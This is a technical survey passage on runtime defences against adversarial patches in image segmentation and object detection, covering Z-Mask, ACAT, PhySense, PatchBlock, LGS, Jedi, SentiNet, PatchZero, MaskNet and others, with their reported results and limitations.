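1. **The layers in S and D.** Rossolini and colleagues chose them by experiment and left an automatic procedure to future work.
2. **The pooling windows and the common grid.** These also came from preliminary tests, with one set of values for the segmentation models and another for the detectors.
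3. **The clean statistics.** Each channel in each selected layer needs a mean and a standard deviation, which Rossolini and colleagues calculated from 500 clean training images.
4. **The eight parameters of the soft thresholds**, four in T₁ and four in T₂.
5. **The detection threshold λ₀.**

The window sizes indicate what kind of attack the settings suit. On Cityscapes images, which are 2048 × 1024 pixels, Z-Mask uses a grid 300 cells wide and 150 high, so each cell covers about 7 × 7 pixels. The shallow heatmap uses four window sizes, from 128 × 64 down to 16 × 8 cells, or about 870 × 440 to 110 × 55 pixels. The deep heatmap uses only two, 128 × 64 and 64 × 32 cells.

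The smallest patch that Rossolini and colleagues tried on Cityscapes, 300 × 150 pixels, fills less than half of the smaller deep window. If the excess activation ended at the patch's edge, averaging over that window would therefore reduce it by more than half. In deep layers the excess spreads beyond the edge, which offsets some of this reduction. For the detectors, Rossolini and colleagues used a grid of 500 × 400 cells, with square windows 40, 25 and 10 cells wide for S and 80 and 40 cells wide for D.

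Fitting the soft thresholds is ordinary supervised learning on a tiny scale. Developers paste patches into 500 training images, so they know the true mask M̄, which is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They then adjust the eight parameters to lower the binary cross-entropy, averaged over all pixels:

$$L_{BCE}=-\operatorname{mean}\big[\bar M\log\tilde M+(1-\bar M)\log(1-\tilde M)\big]$$

The loss is small when M̃ is close to 1 on the patch and close to 0 elsewhere. Fifteen passes over the data were enough.

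Thresholds fitted only to full-strength digital patches could miss printed ones, whose signal is weaker. Rossolini and colleagues therefore included patches they had optimised partly for low activations, with β between 0.5 and 1. Finally, they calculated d for the clean and patched images and chose λ₀ from the resulting trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

With only eight parameters to fit, this defence is less likely to memorise particular patches than one that trains a whole network on them. But the fit still depends on examples produced by the same kind of optimisation, against the same model, as the digital patches in the main test. Good results on that test therefore don't show that the thresholds would work against a different kind of attack.

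### Results on digital patches

For the main test, Rossolini and colleagues pasted patches into 500 validation images from Cityscapes and 5,000 from COCO. They had optimised each patch on 100 images without using knowledge of the defence. The patches for segmentation models were optimised to cause any wrong label. Those for detectors were optimised to make the model misclassify objects while keeping their boxes in place, but in practice they often lowered the detector's confidence until it missed the objects.

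The table gives mIoU for the three segmentation models and mAP for the three detectors. The large patch measured 600 × 300 pixels on Cityscapes and 200 × 200 on COCO, and the random pattern was the same size.

| Model | Clean, no defence | Clean, Z-Mask | Random pattern, no defence | Large patch, no defence | Large patch, Z-Mask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BiseNet | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.653 | 0.220 | 0.621 |
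| ICNet | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.746 | 0.430 | 0.747 |
| DDRNet | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.761 | 0.532 | 0.691 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.308 | 0.164 | 0.300 |
| SSD | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.072 | 0.205 |
| RetinaNet | 0.359 | 0.355 | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.305 |

On BiseNet, the large patch lowered mIoU by 0.433 compared with the random pattern, and Z-Mask recovered 0.401 of that loss, or 93%. It recovered about the same share on Faster R-CNN and SSD, all of the loss on ICNet, and only 69% on DDRNet.

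The medium patch (150 × 150 pixels) reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.140, lower than the large patch did, and Z-Mask raised it to 0.302. Rossolini and colleagues didn't test a random pattern of the medium size. Such a pattern would cover less of the image than the large one, so the best possible score probably lies between 0.308 and the clean 0.357.

The detectors had little lost performance to recover when the patches were small (100 × 100 pixels). Faster R-CNN scored 0.337 with the patch and no defence, and 0.335 with Z-Mask. Z-Mask slightly lowered SSD's score, from 0.245 to 0.237.

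RetinaNet's results are even less informative. The large patch lowered its mAP by only 0.025 compared with the random pattern, and the medium one left it at 0.304 without a defence. Z-Mask's score of 0.305 on the large patch looks good mainly because the attack was weak. RetinaNet isn't immune to patches, since Zheng and colleagues later reduced its average precision on people to 25.84 out of 100, averaged over several attacks.

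SSD also lost accuracy on clean images, from 0.264 to 0.253, a relative loss of about 4%. The other models lost at most 0.004. Z-Mask alters an image only when d exceeds λ₀, so a change in the clean score means that it wrongly flagged some clean images as attacked.

### Comparison with MaskNet and LGS

Rossolini and colleagues ran the same test with their own versions of two other defences. MaskNet is a separate network that learns to output a defence mask, and Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where pixel values change rapidly. With the large patch, the three defences scored as follows:

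| Model | Z-Mask | MaskNet | LGS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BiseNet | 0.621 | 0.535 | 0.320 |
| ICNet | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.528 |
| DDRNet | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.642 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.244 |
| SSD | 0.205 | 0.113 | 0.163 |
| RetinaNet | 0.305 | 0.212 | 0.297 |

Z-Mask performed best on every model with both the large and medium patches. Its lead over MaskNet on DDRNet is negligible, and the comparison with MaskNet on SSD and RetinaNet means little because Rossolini and colleagues had trouble training MaskNet for those two detectors. MaskNet lowered SSD's mAP to 0.180 even on clean images.

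LGS did better than Z-Mask when the patch was small or harmless. On Faster R-CNN with the small patch, LGS scored 0.354 and Z-Mask scored 0.335. LGS scored slightly lower on clean images, at 0.350. The patch is very unlikely to have helped the detector, so differences of a few thousandths in these tables are best ignored.

LGS fell far behind where the patches did serious harm. In the example masks, it traced the patch's edges precisely but didn't suppress the interior enough to stop the attack. It also dimmed harmless objects with fine texture. MaskNet tended to cover other parts of the scene along with the patch. Rossolini and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewards better predictions in general, not only patch removal.

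An independent test reversed the order of Z-Mask and LGS. Zheng and colleagues used hiding attacks on people, with images of 416 × 416 pixels, and measured average precision on the class "person" on a scale from 0 to 100. A detected box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box (their shared area divided by the area they cover together) reached 0.5. For the three detectors that both teams tested, the averages over all attacks were:

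| Detector | No defence | Z-Mask | LGS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.37 | 62.25 | 80.55 |
| SSD | 16.59 | 56.65 | 64.91 |
| RetinaNet | 25.84 | 51.00 | 75.78 |

Z-Mask still helped on all three, but LGS helped more, by between 8 and 25 points. This later result makes it hard to treat Z-Mask's earlier lead as a general property of the method, though it doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong, because the tests differ in their attacks, images and metric. One possible reason for the different results is that Z-Mask is tuned by hand. Zheng and colleagues needed their own version of it for 11 detectors, and a poor choice of layers or windows could make it much less accurate. LGS works on the image alone and needs no settings for particular layers.

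### Printed patches, and what a detection score leaves out

For printed patches, Rossolini and colleagues kept the settings they had fitted on digital patches. On their mixture of APRICOT and COCO photographs, Z-Mask's detection AUC was 0.986 for Faster R-CNN and 0.987 for RetinaNet, slightly higher than HN's and FPDA's. They left out SSD because it shrinks every image to 300 × 300 pixels. At that size the printed patches were only a few pixels across and no longer fooled it.

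This is better evidence of generalisation than the digital test, because other researchers made the APRICOT patches and designed them for appearing attacks, which the fitting had not covered. However, the 1,011 photographs in APRICOT show only 60 different patches, according to Zheng and colleagues.

The AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so a high value doesn't rule out frequent errors at the single threshold a deployed system uses. Rossolini and colleagues chose their threshold, λ₀, with digital patches. A printed patch with weaker activations could rank above nearly every clean photograph but still fall below λ₀, and so be missed. On SSD, the threshold instead caused false alarms, which lowered clean mAP even though Z-Mask's AUC for the digital patches was 1.00 on every model.

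The AUC also depends only on d, so it would be the same if every mask were in the wrong place, and it doesn't measure whether the detector finds the right objects after masking. For printed patches, Rossolini and colleagues report no mAP or mIoU, only example photographs in which the masks cover large parts of the patches and the predictions improve. Mask accuracy alone wouldn't have shown how well the defence works, because in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the defence that located patches most accurately did not leave attackers with the lowest success rate.

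## Can a defence follow an attack through video in real time?

Z-Mask relies on deep layers to tell a patch from harmless clutter. By the time the model has computed those layers, the patch has distorted features well beyond its own position, so deleting only the activations at that position would leave the rest of the distortion. Z-Mask therefore needs a second pass, on the masked image.

The delay from the second pass hardly matters for a single photograph, but a vehicle or robot gets a new frame every few hundredths of a second, and a patch on a billboard can stay in view for many seconds. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the model takes 25 milliseconds per frame. One pass fits into the 33 milliseconds between frames, but two take 50, so the system has to skip frames or fall behind for as long as the patch is visible. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 centimetres in the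 extra 25 milliseconds.

In *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications*, Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2023) proposed Adversarial-Channel Attention Tracing (ACAT) to avoid most of the second passes. They presented it at the ICCPS conference in 2024. ACAT relies on the similarity between consecutive frames. Once a slower defence has found a patch, ACAT records which channels of a shallow layer the patch excites most and looks for the same pattern in the next frame. The patch's influence has not spread far at that layer, so ACAT can delete that influence there and let the same pass continue.

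### How ACAT tracks a patch

ACAT can't find a patch by itself. It needs a starting mask from another defence, which in the main tests was Z-Mask, and on that frame the model still runs twice. ACAT then takes the activations of one shallow layer and calculates a weight for each channel k:

$$\sigma_k=N\big(\text{mean of }h_k\text{ inside the patch}\;-\;\text{mean of }h_k\text{ outside it}\big)$$

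The function N replaces negative differences with 0 and rescales the results so that the smallest weight is 0 and the largest is 1. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo call the sequence of these weights over time the adversarial trace.

Suppose a layer has three channels, with means of 5, 1 and 2 inside the patch and 1, 1 and 1.5 outside it. The differences are 4, 0 and 0.5, so the weights are 1, 0 and 0.125. The second channel is useless for finding this patch because its mean is the same inside and outside.

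In the next frame, ACAT uses the weights to add up the channels at each position:

$$H_{i,j}=\sum_k \sigma_k^{\,2}\,h_{k,i,j}$$

Squaring makes the small weights even smaller, so the three weights become 1, 0 and 0.016. If this frame also contains a fence that strongly excites the second and third channels, the sums are as follows:

| Area | Activations | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---:|---:|
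| Patch | 5, 1, 2 | 8.0 | 5.03 |
| Fence | 1, 6, 5 | 12.0 | 1.08 |
| Road | 1, 1, 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.02 |

By the plain sum, the fence looks more suspicious than the patch. The weights reverse the order without any help from a deep layer.

Z-Mask can use a fixed threshold because its heatmap is always in Z-scores. ACAT's weights change with the attack, which changes the heatmap's scale, so it calculates a new threshold on every frame and applies it to the next. The threshold is the highest heatmap value in the background plus a safety margin, which is the difference between the 70th percentile and the mean of the same values. The printed formula takes these values from the patch area, but that would put the threshold above the patch's own peak, so the background was presumably meant. ACAT also widens the mask slightly for this calculation, to allow for stray activations around the patch's border.

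While a trace exists, ACAT handles each frame in four steps:

1. Run the model as far as the chosen shallow layer.
2. Calculate the weighted heatmap, smooth it to remove isolated spikes, and apply the threshold to get a mask.
3. If the mask marks fewer cells than a set minimum, discard the trace, finish the pass without masking, and let Z-Mask check the next frame.
4. Otherwise, set every channel to zero at the marked positions and run the remaining layers. Use the mask to update the weights and the threshold.

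With the model split into a shallow part and a deep part, step 4 produces the output

$$y=f_{\text{deep}}\big(f_{\text{shallow}}(x)\odot M\big)$$

so the two parts together make up one ordinary pass. Masking inside a layer is slightly less clean than masking the image. Each activation depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, so cells just outside the mask already contain some of the patch's influence. In a shallow layer this neighbourhood is small.

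The reset rule in step 3 assumes that a tiny mask means the patch is too small or too far away to do much harm. Z-Mask doesn't run while ACAT is tracking, so if a second patch came into view and excited different channels, ACAT could miss it until the next reset. Mistakes can also persist, since each frame's mask determines the weights for the next. In simulated driving scenes, ACAT sometimes reset often when it started from Z-Mask's masks but rarely when it started from perfect ones.

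### How accurately ACAT locates patches in video

No complete video benchmark with physical attacks was available, so Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo made their own from three Cityscapes driving sequences. They pasted a patch into every frame and moved it along a smooth path, up to 500 pixels left or right of the centre and 300 above or below it. The patch's size varied by 30% in each direction, and part of it could move out of the frame.

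The tests used two patches for each of two segmentation models, BiseNet and DDRNet. The patches were optimised partly for low activations, with β of 0.6 and 0.8. The videos have no labels for the objects in the street, so the tests measured mask IoU, which is the area shared by the predicted and true patch regions divided by the total area they cover. The table gives it as a percentage. All the ACAT results start from a perfect mask.

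| Model and patch | Z-Mask | ACAT, no channel weights | ACAT, weights from inside means only | Full ACAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BiseNet, β = 0.6 | 66 | 11.9 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| BiseNet, β = 0.8 | 75 | 16.2 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| DDRNet, β = 0.6 | 70 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 86.1 |
| DDRNet, β = 0.8 | 72 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 86.4 |

On DDRNet, the shallow layer was useless without channel weights. Weights based only on each channel's mean inside the patch barely helped, probably because channels that are strong across the whole frame also received high weights. Subtracting each channel's mean outside the patch raised mask IoU to 77% and 85%. Smoothing the heatmap and updating the trace produced the rest of the improvement.

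The choice of layer mattered just as much. ACAT normally uses a DDRNet layer with a grid of 128 × 256 cells, each covering 8 × 8 pixels. Rossolini and colleagues also tried deeper layers, with cells 16 and then 32 pixels wide. Mask IoU fell from 86% to 72% and then 52% for the β = 0.6 patch, and from 86% to 61% and then 50% for the β = 0.8 patch. The masks from the deeper layers spilled over the patch's edges, so the single-pass approach works well only near the input.

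Comparing Z-Mask with the last column is unfair because ACAT was given the patch's location at the start, while Z-Mask had to find it. In a more realistic test, ACAT took its starting mask from Z-Mask and still located the patches more accurately than Z-Mask. This held even when ACAT updated the trace and threshold only occasionally. Rossolini and colleagues attribute this partly to the fairly static sequences, in which the patch kept activating similar channels. They expect more dynamic scenes to need more frequent updates.

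The larger weakness is that every patch in these videos was digital. The patches changed only in position and size, so they were much easier to follow than physical patches, which are also subject to the sensor noise and changes in lighting and viewpoint that *AdvScene* (2026) lists. A printed patch that passes from sunlight into shadow, or is filmed from an increasingly steep angle, might activate different channels from one second to the next. Mask IoU also does not show whether the model labelled the rest of the street correctly.

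### What one pass saves

Rossolini and colleagues timed the defences on the same attacked videos. Z-Mask roughly doubled the running time when it detected an attack but added little otherwise. It therefore suits ACAT, which does nothing until an attack appears. ACAT's average time was close to that of LGS, which only filters the image. MaskNet was slower because its second network runs on every frame.

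If a patch stays in view for 60 frames, Z-Mask needs 120 passes. ACAT needs 61 if it never resets, plus the time to calculate its heatmaps. But ACAT still needs two passes on the frame where it first detects the patch, and again for each new detection after a reset. A controller with a fixed deadline has to allow time for both passes or accept a late result when the attack appears.

The test machine had eight NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPUs, which are far more powerful than the processors in most robots. The saving of nearly one pass per frame should carry over to less powerful hardware, but the measured times won't.

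### Checking objects against their size and motion

Video also shows how objects behave, which a patch can't easily change. A car labelled "pedestrian" is still the size of a car and still moves like one. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to work out its own label for each detected object, without looking for a patch. It treats a mismatch with the detector's label as an attack.

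A separate model first places each object in a three-dimensional box and follows it over time. PhySense then gathers evidence of four kinds:

- **Size.** It compares the box's dimensions with those of labelled objects in existing datasets.
- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions of the object's surface, which may show metal or clothing, for example.
- **Behaviour.** A neural network recognises patterns of movement, such as a turn, from the object's position, speed and acceleration.
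- **Interactions.** Fixed rules identify relations between nearby road users, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

PhySense links interacting objects in a graph and chooses the set of labels that best fits all the evidence. It carries labels over to the next frame if they agree with the detector and stay consistent over time, so it can focus on new or suspicious objects.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense with simulated patches and light projections on two driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and on videos from the CARLA driving simulator. PhySense detected more than 99% of the misclassified objects and restored the correct label for at least 98%. When they removed size from the evidence, correction accuracy fell from 98% to 70%, the largest drop from removing any of the four types of evidence. On nuScenes and CARLA, PhySense also changed about 5% of the labels that were already right,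 mostly by confusing cars with trucks, which rarely changes what a vehicle should do.

The components of the first version took 70 milliseconds in total, more than half of it spent on texture. Yu and colleagues reduced the average to 37 milliseconds, in addition to the detector's own time, by running tasks in parallel and overlapping processing stages on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. In the simulator, the delay shifted a car's path by an average of less than 3 centimetres along each axis.

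They also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, following cars that carried printed patches, screens or projected patterns. Correction accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects sometimes blocked the view. The average running time was 39 milliseconds. The screens and projections often failed to fool the detector in daylight, so they ran those tests in the dark or indoors.

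These physical tests are more realistic than ACAT's, but they cover a different threat. PhySense corrects the labels of objects that the detector has found, so if a hiding attack removes a pedestrian from the detector's output, PhySense has no object to check.

Motion alone would not have been enough. PercepGuard, an earlier defence that predicts an object's label from the path of its bounding box, detected 95.9% of the attacks in the same comparison but restored only 72.7% of the labels. Physical attacks often work on some frames and fail on others, so the boxes seemed to jump. The jumps resembled high speed, so PercepGuard labelled some cyclists as vehicles.

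### Running a defence on low-power hardware

Small robots and cameras may not have enough graphics processor (GPU) time left for a defence. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, DATE conference, 2026) runs on the device's ordinary processor (CPU) while the vision model runs on the GPU.

PatchBlock cuts each image into overlapping squares 50 pixels wide. It measures the mutual information between neighbouring squares, which is how well the pixel values in one predict those in the next. This tends to be abnormally high within an adversarial patch. An outlier detector, an isolation forest, then repeatedly splits the squares into groups and marks the 1% that are easiest to separate from the rest. PatchBlock rebuilds the marked squares from their strongest components, keeping 85% to 90% of the original variation, and passes the repaired image to the model.

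On ImageNet photographs with inserted patches, PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3% to about 69% on a laptop, compared with 79% on clean images. The running times in seconds per image were:

| Device | ResNet-50 alone | PatchBlock, ImageNet images | PatchBlock, person detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laptop (Lambda Tensorbook) | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.326 |
| Jetson Orin | 0.061 | 0.204 | 0.782 |
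| Jetson Orin Nano | 0.072 | 0.318 | 1.384 |

The person-detection images were larger, at 416 × 416 pixels instead of 224 × 224. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe these times as feasible for real-time use, but the Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, would process fewer than one person-detection image a second. Running PatchBlock on the CPU leaves the GPU free, but the model still can't start on a frame until PatchBlock has finished with it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also suggest processing several frames in a batch, which keeps both processors busier but can make the earliest frame in the batch wait longer.

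PatchBlock also treats every image separately. A version that reused the previous frame's result, as ACAT does, might run much faster, but the published tests use only still images.

### Tests on filmed patches

As of 2026, there appears to be no published test of ACAT on filmed video of a printed patch. This is a common gap. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that researchers often evaluate patches only digitally and, when they do run physical tests, tend to present isolated successes.

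The closest recent evidence comes from *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025), a defence that replaces suspicious areas of an image with generated content. Ma and colleagues tested it on 600 frames from videos of a person wearing a printed patch 12 inches square, filmed indoors, in outdoor light and in shadow. Without a defence, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the conditions. DisPatch reduced this to between 17% and 26%. The test was strict, since a person counted as hidden unless the detector was more than 90% confident. But DisPatch processes each frame separately and takes about 0.32 seconds per image on an A100, so Ma and colleagues recommend it mainly for analysing recordings.

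An average over frames also doesn't show how the failures are spread over time. At 30 frames a second, a detector that misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames might lose them for one frame in every five, which tracking software can usually bridge, or for a full second out of every five. For driving, a more informative measure is the longest unbroken run of frames in which the detector misses the person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) measured this in footage of a person with a patch, filmed from inside a vehicle. The tests compared attacks, not defences, but the same measure would suit a defence like ACAT. The tracking software would also need to withstand attack, since *PapMOT* (2025) describes printable patches that disrupt how trackers link objects between frames.

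## How else can the attacked region be found and removed?

Z-Mask and ACAT rely on a model's activations, so developers have to tune them for each model. Many other defences look for odd textures, regions with too much influence on the label, or objects that don't belong in the scene. Most clean the image before it reaches the model, so one defence can protect several models. But each depends on an assumption about what patches are like, and a patch that doesn't fit the assumption can evade the defence.

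### Sharp changes and high entropy

An ordinary optimised patch looks like brightly coloured noise. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS), which already appeared in the comparisons with Z-Mask, looks for the sharp changes between neighbouring pixels in such patterns. As Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) describe it in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, it has three steps:

1. Calculate how quickly the pixel values change at each point, horizontally and vertically combined, and rescale the results to between 0 and 1 across the image.
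2. Cut this gradient map into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and set every block with an average of 0.1 or less to zero.
3. Darken the image in proportion to what remains:

$$T(x)=x\odot\big(1-\lambda\,\bar g(x)\big)$$

Here ḡ is the filtered gradient map and λ sets the strength. LGS caps λḡ at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and any pixel with a gradient above about 0.43 turns black.

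Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs. They put the patches near the borders, where they rarely covered the main object, and optimised them against the undefended classifier. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Defence | Clean | Patch on 2% of image | 3% | 4% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.7 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 55.7 |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |

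Stronger damping slightly lowers accuracy on clean images, but its benefits outweigh that loss as the patches grow. The results are good for such a simple method, but they date from 2018, and attackers have since had good reason to make smoother patches.

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, made smooth patches by adding a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. When patches were optimised against YOLOv3 for 100 steps, the detector with LGS scored an mAP of 73.3 (out of 100) against ordinary patches but only 58.5 against smooth ones. Smooth patches took longer to become effective. After 10 steps, the undefended detector still scored 52.4 against them, compared with 6.0 against ordinary patches. By step 100, both kinds had reduced its score to almost zero. Zheng and colleagues note that most current patches use the same penalty.

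Jedi, a later defence by Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), measures entropy instead, which is how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

If we sort brightness into 16 ranges, p_k is the share of the window's pixels in range k. A blank wall has an entropy of 0, and a window with equal numbers of pixels in every range has the maximum of 4. Entropy doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth patch can still have high entropy if it contains many brightness values in a small area.

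*SpaNN* (2025), which proposes a different defence, gives pseudocode for Jedi. Jedi first makes an entropy map and discards everything below a threshold calculated from that map and from statistics on clean images. This often leaves a patchy outline, so an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) completes the shape. Jedi then thresholds the result again, repairs the marked pixels and runs the model on the repaired image. The version in *SpaNN* also runs the model on the original image and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ. Masking a harmless object, such as a hedge, therefore causes no alarm unless it changes the output.

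Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and recovers the right output in up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for LGS. In *False Positives Matter* (AAAI 2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues later tested Jedi on patches that look like ordinary pictures. They counted a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it, and by that measure Jedi found only 5% of patches that looked like flowers. Jedi and every other defence they tested did find all of the noise-like patches on Cityscapes street scenes. A picture of a flower is no more varied than many real objects, so no entropy threshold can separate the two reliably.

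*Saliuitl* (2025) makes the broader criticism that most earlier defences rely on a fixed threshold for entropy, activations or some other quantity. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on a busy market street may miss a patch on a plain wall.

### The region that drives the prediction

A patch has to change the model's output, however natural it looks. For a classifier, a saliency map shows which parts of the image contributed most to the predicted label, so a successful patch should stand out on it. But on a clean image, the most influential region is usually the real object. When Naseer and colleagues tested a defence that processes the most salient area, accuracy with 2% patches rose from 11.0% to 67.7%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 52.8%.

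Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, get round this by checking what the suspicious region does to other images. Their defence, also called SentiNet, finds the region with Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a classifier's output:

$$L^c=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\text{mean over positions of }\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}$$

A^k is the grid of activations in channel k of a late layer, and y^c is the score of class c. The weight α is large if raising the channel's activations would raise that score, so L^c highlights the places where such channels are active. SentiNet then proceeds as follows:

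1. Make a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class, and keep everything above 15% of its peak.
2. Cut the image into segments and classify them separately, to find other classes that may be present. Make a second set of masks by subtracting the regions that support those classes.
3. Paste each suspicious region onto 100 clean test images, and count how often the model now gives them the label of the original image.
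4. Repeat the pasting with random noise in place of the region's content, and record the model's average confidence.
5. Compare the two numbers with a curve fitted to clean examples.

The noise test helps SentiNet distinguish large harmless regions from attacks. If a cut-out of a dog covers most of a test image, the model may well label it "dog", but noise of the same size would also hide the original object and lower the model's confidence. SentiNet looks for regions that, like a small adversarial patch, can change the label of nearly every test image even though noise of the same size has little effect.

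Chou and colleagues pasted the "toaster" patch by Brown and colleagues onto 400 photographs, covering about a quarter of each. The patch fooled VGG-16 on 338 of them, and SentiNet flagged 333 of those. SentiNet also flagged 4.8% of clean images. In a video of a banana, it flagged 93.7% of the 541 frames with a printed patch and 9.8% of the 610 frames without one. A majority vote over ten frames removed the errors in both sets of frames. As implemented, SentiNet took about five seconds per image.

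SentiNet's test assumes that the patch is universal. A patch made for a single scene might not affect the test images, so SentiNet could pass it as harmless. Grad-CAM also needs an output to explain. Chiang and colleagues point out that saliency maps are hard to apply to detectors because an attacker can simply lower the detector's confidence that an object is present. If a hiding attack has removed a pedestrian from the output, there is no "pedestrian" label left to trace back to the patch.

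*Jujutsu*, by Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), also starts from the idea that a patch has an outsized influence on the prediction, but then masks part of the suspicious area to try to restore the right label. In one of its own tests, it detected over 97% of attacked images, with false alarms on 0.67% of clean ones. That false-alarm rate is much lower than SentiNet's, though the tests used different patches. *Jujutsu* is also a defence for classifiers.

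### Networks trained to find patches

Developers can also paste patches into photographs and train a second network to mark them. PatchZero by Xu and colleagues uses a segmentation network that gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. The defence masks pixels with a probability above 0.5, widens the mask by a few pixels and fills it with the average colour of the training images. The segmentation network is trained first on patches designed to fool only the vision model, then on patches designed to fool both networks.

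On ImageNet, a gradient-based patch attack called Masked PGD lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 81.6% to 14.4%, and PatchZero raised it to 75.6%. Because PatchZero's network classifies pixels rather than whole shapes, it also worked on patch shapes it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on square patches raised an object detector's mAP from 0 to 20.7 against a mixture of diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches, compared with 27.3 on clean images.

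The type of attack used in training mattered more. Xu and colleagues trained versions of PatchZero on different attacks and tested them on the Masked Carlini-Wagner attack, whose patches have less extreme pixel values. The version trained on that attack reached 77.4% accuracy, while the two trained on more conspicuous patches reached 71.7% and 67.0%. The version trained on Masked Carlini-Wagner patches worked well against the more conspicuous ones. It therefore makes sense to train on the patches that are hardest to see, but developers can only do this with attacks they already know about. PatchZero also missed a patch whose texture resembled the background.

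MaskNet, by Chiang and colleagues, needs no true masks for training. It is a U-Net, a common segmentation network, that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the defence multiplies the image by these numbers. The vision model's own error provides the training signal:

$$\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p}\;\mathrm{Loss}\big(f(x'\odot g(x';\xi)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here g is MaskNet, ξ is its weights, and x′ is an image containing the patch p. Each training step searches for the most harmful patch (the inner maximum), then adjusts ξ to reduce the harm. The detector f stays fixed.

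On COCO, MaskNet raised YOLOv3's mAP under attack from 26.1 to 46.8 and lowered it on clean images only from 52.3 to 52.0. A patch of random noise gave 48.1 without a defence, so MaskNet recovered nearly all the mAP lost to the attack. On INRIA, a set of photographs of people, mAP with MaskNet reached 88.6 and fell to between 81 and 82.5 when Chiang and colleagues moved the patches, resized them or changed their proportions. They had trained the detector along with MaskNet for INRIA, so this is not strictly a result for a runtime defence.

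Three further methods use labelled patches in other ways. Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a U-Net to mark the patch and relies on patch shapes learned in training. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector can report, which adds almost no processing time but requires retraining the detector. NAPGuard is a separate detector for naturalistic patches. It marks each one with a rectangle, so removing an irregular patch also removes some of the scene around it. According to Zheng and colleagues, these three methods have almost no effect on clean images, which is the main advantage of learning from examples.

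The main weakness is the choice of training examples. Zheng and colleagues tested the published version of SAC against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch for clothing, and the detectors' average precision on people was 4.2 out of 100. When they retrained SAC on a larger and more varied collection of patches, which didn't include AdvCloak, the figure rose to 71.3. The same retraining raised NAPGuard's score from 52.2 to 73.2, but Ad-YOLO's only from 18.3 to 22.4. Poor training data can also make a defence worse, as when retraining on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches lowered NAPGuard's score on AdvCloak to 43.9.

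Ad-YOLO has a further problem with appearing attacks, because the same network has to recognise both people and patches. When a patch made the detector report a person who wasn't there, Ad-YOLO also labelled the patch "person", so it left the patch in the image.

### Regions that a model of clean images cannot reproduce

A defence might avoid the need for example patches by learning only what clean images look like. NutNet does this with an autoencoder. It cuts the image into small blocks, rebuilds each one, and puts grey over any block that the autoencoder reproduces badly. An ordinary autoencoder may reproduce patches well too, which would make it useless for detecting them. NutNet's training is therefore designed to limit the autoencoder to clean content, and the small blocks keep the reconstruction task simple.

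DIFFender locates the patch and restores the area with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use to create or alter pictures by removing noise step by step. A separate text prompt guides the model in each task.

These methods assume that clean content is easy to reproduce and adversarial content is not. Most of their problems come from the first half of that assumption, since a face, a shop window or a sign with small writing may also be hard to reproduce. Jing and colleagues found that NutNet caught 85% of the flower patches but wrongly covered a noticeable area in nearly every image. It caught less than 8% of another type, called P1. Patches made with an image generator may be especially hard for these methods to detect, because the attacker has kept them close to what image generators naturally produce.

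Defences can also make detectors less accurate on clean images. Zheng and colleagues tested Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, on clean images and measured an average precision of 92.2 without a defence, 86.3 with NutNet and 76.3 with DIFFender. They had to rebuild part of DIFFender because the published code was incomplete, so its score may understate the original method's performance.

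### Defences built from large pretrained models

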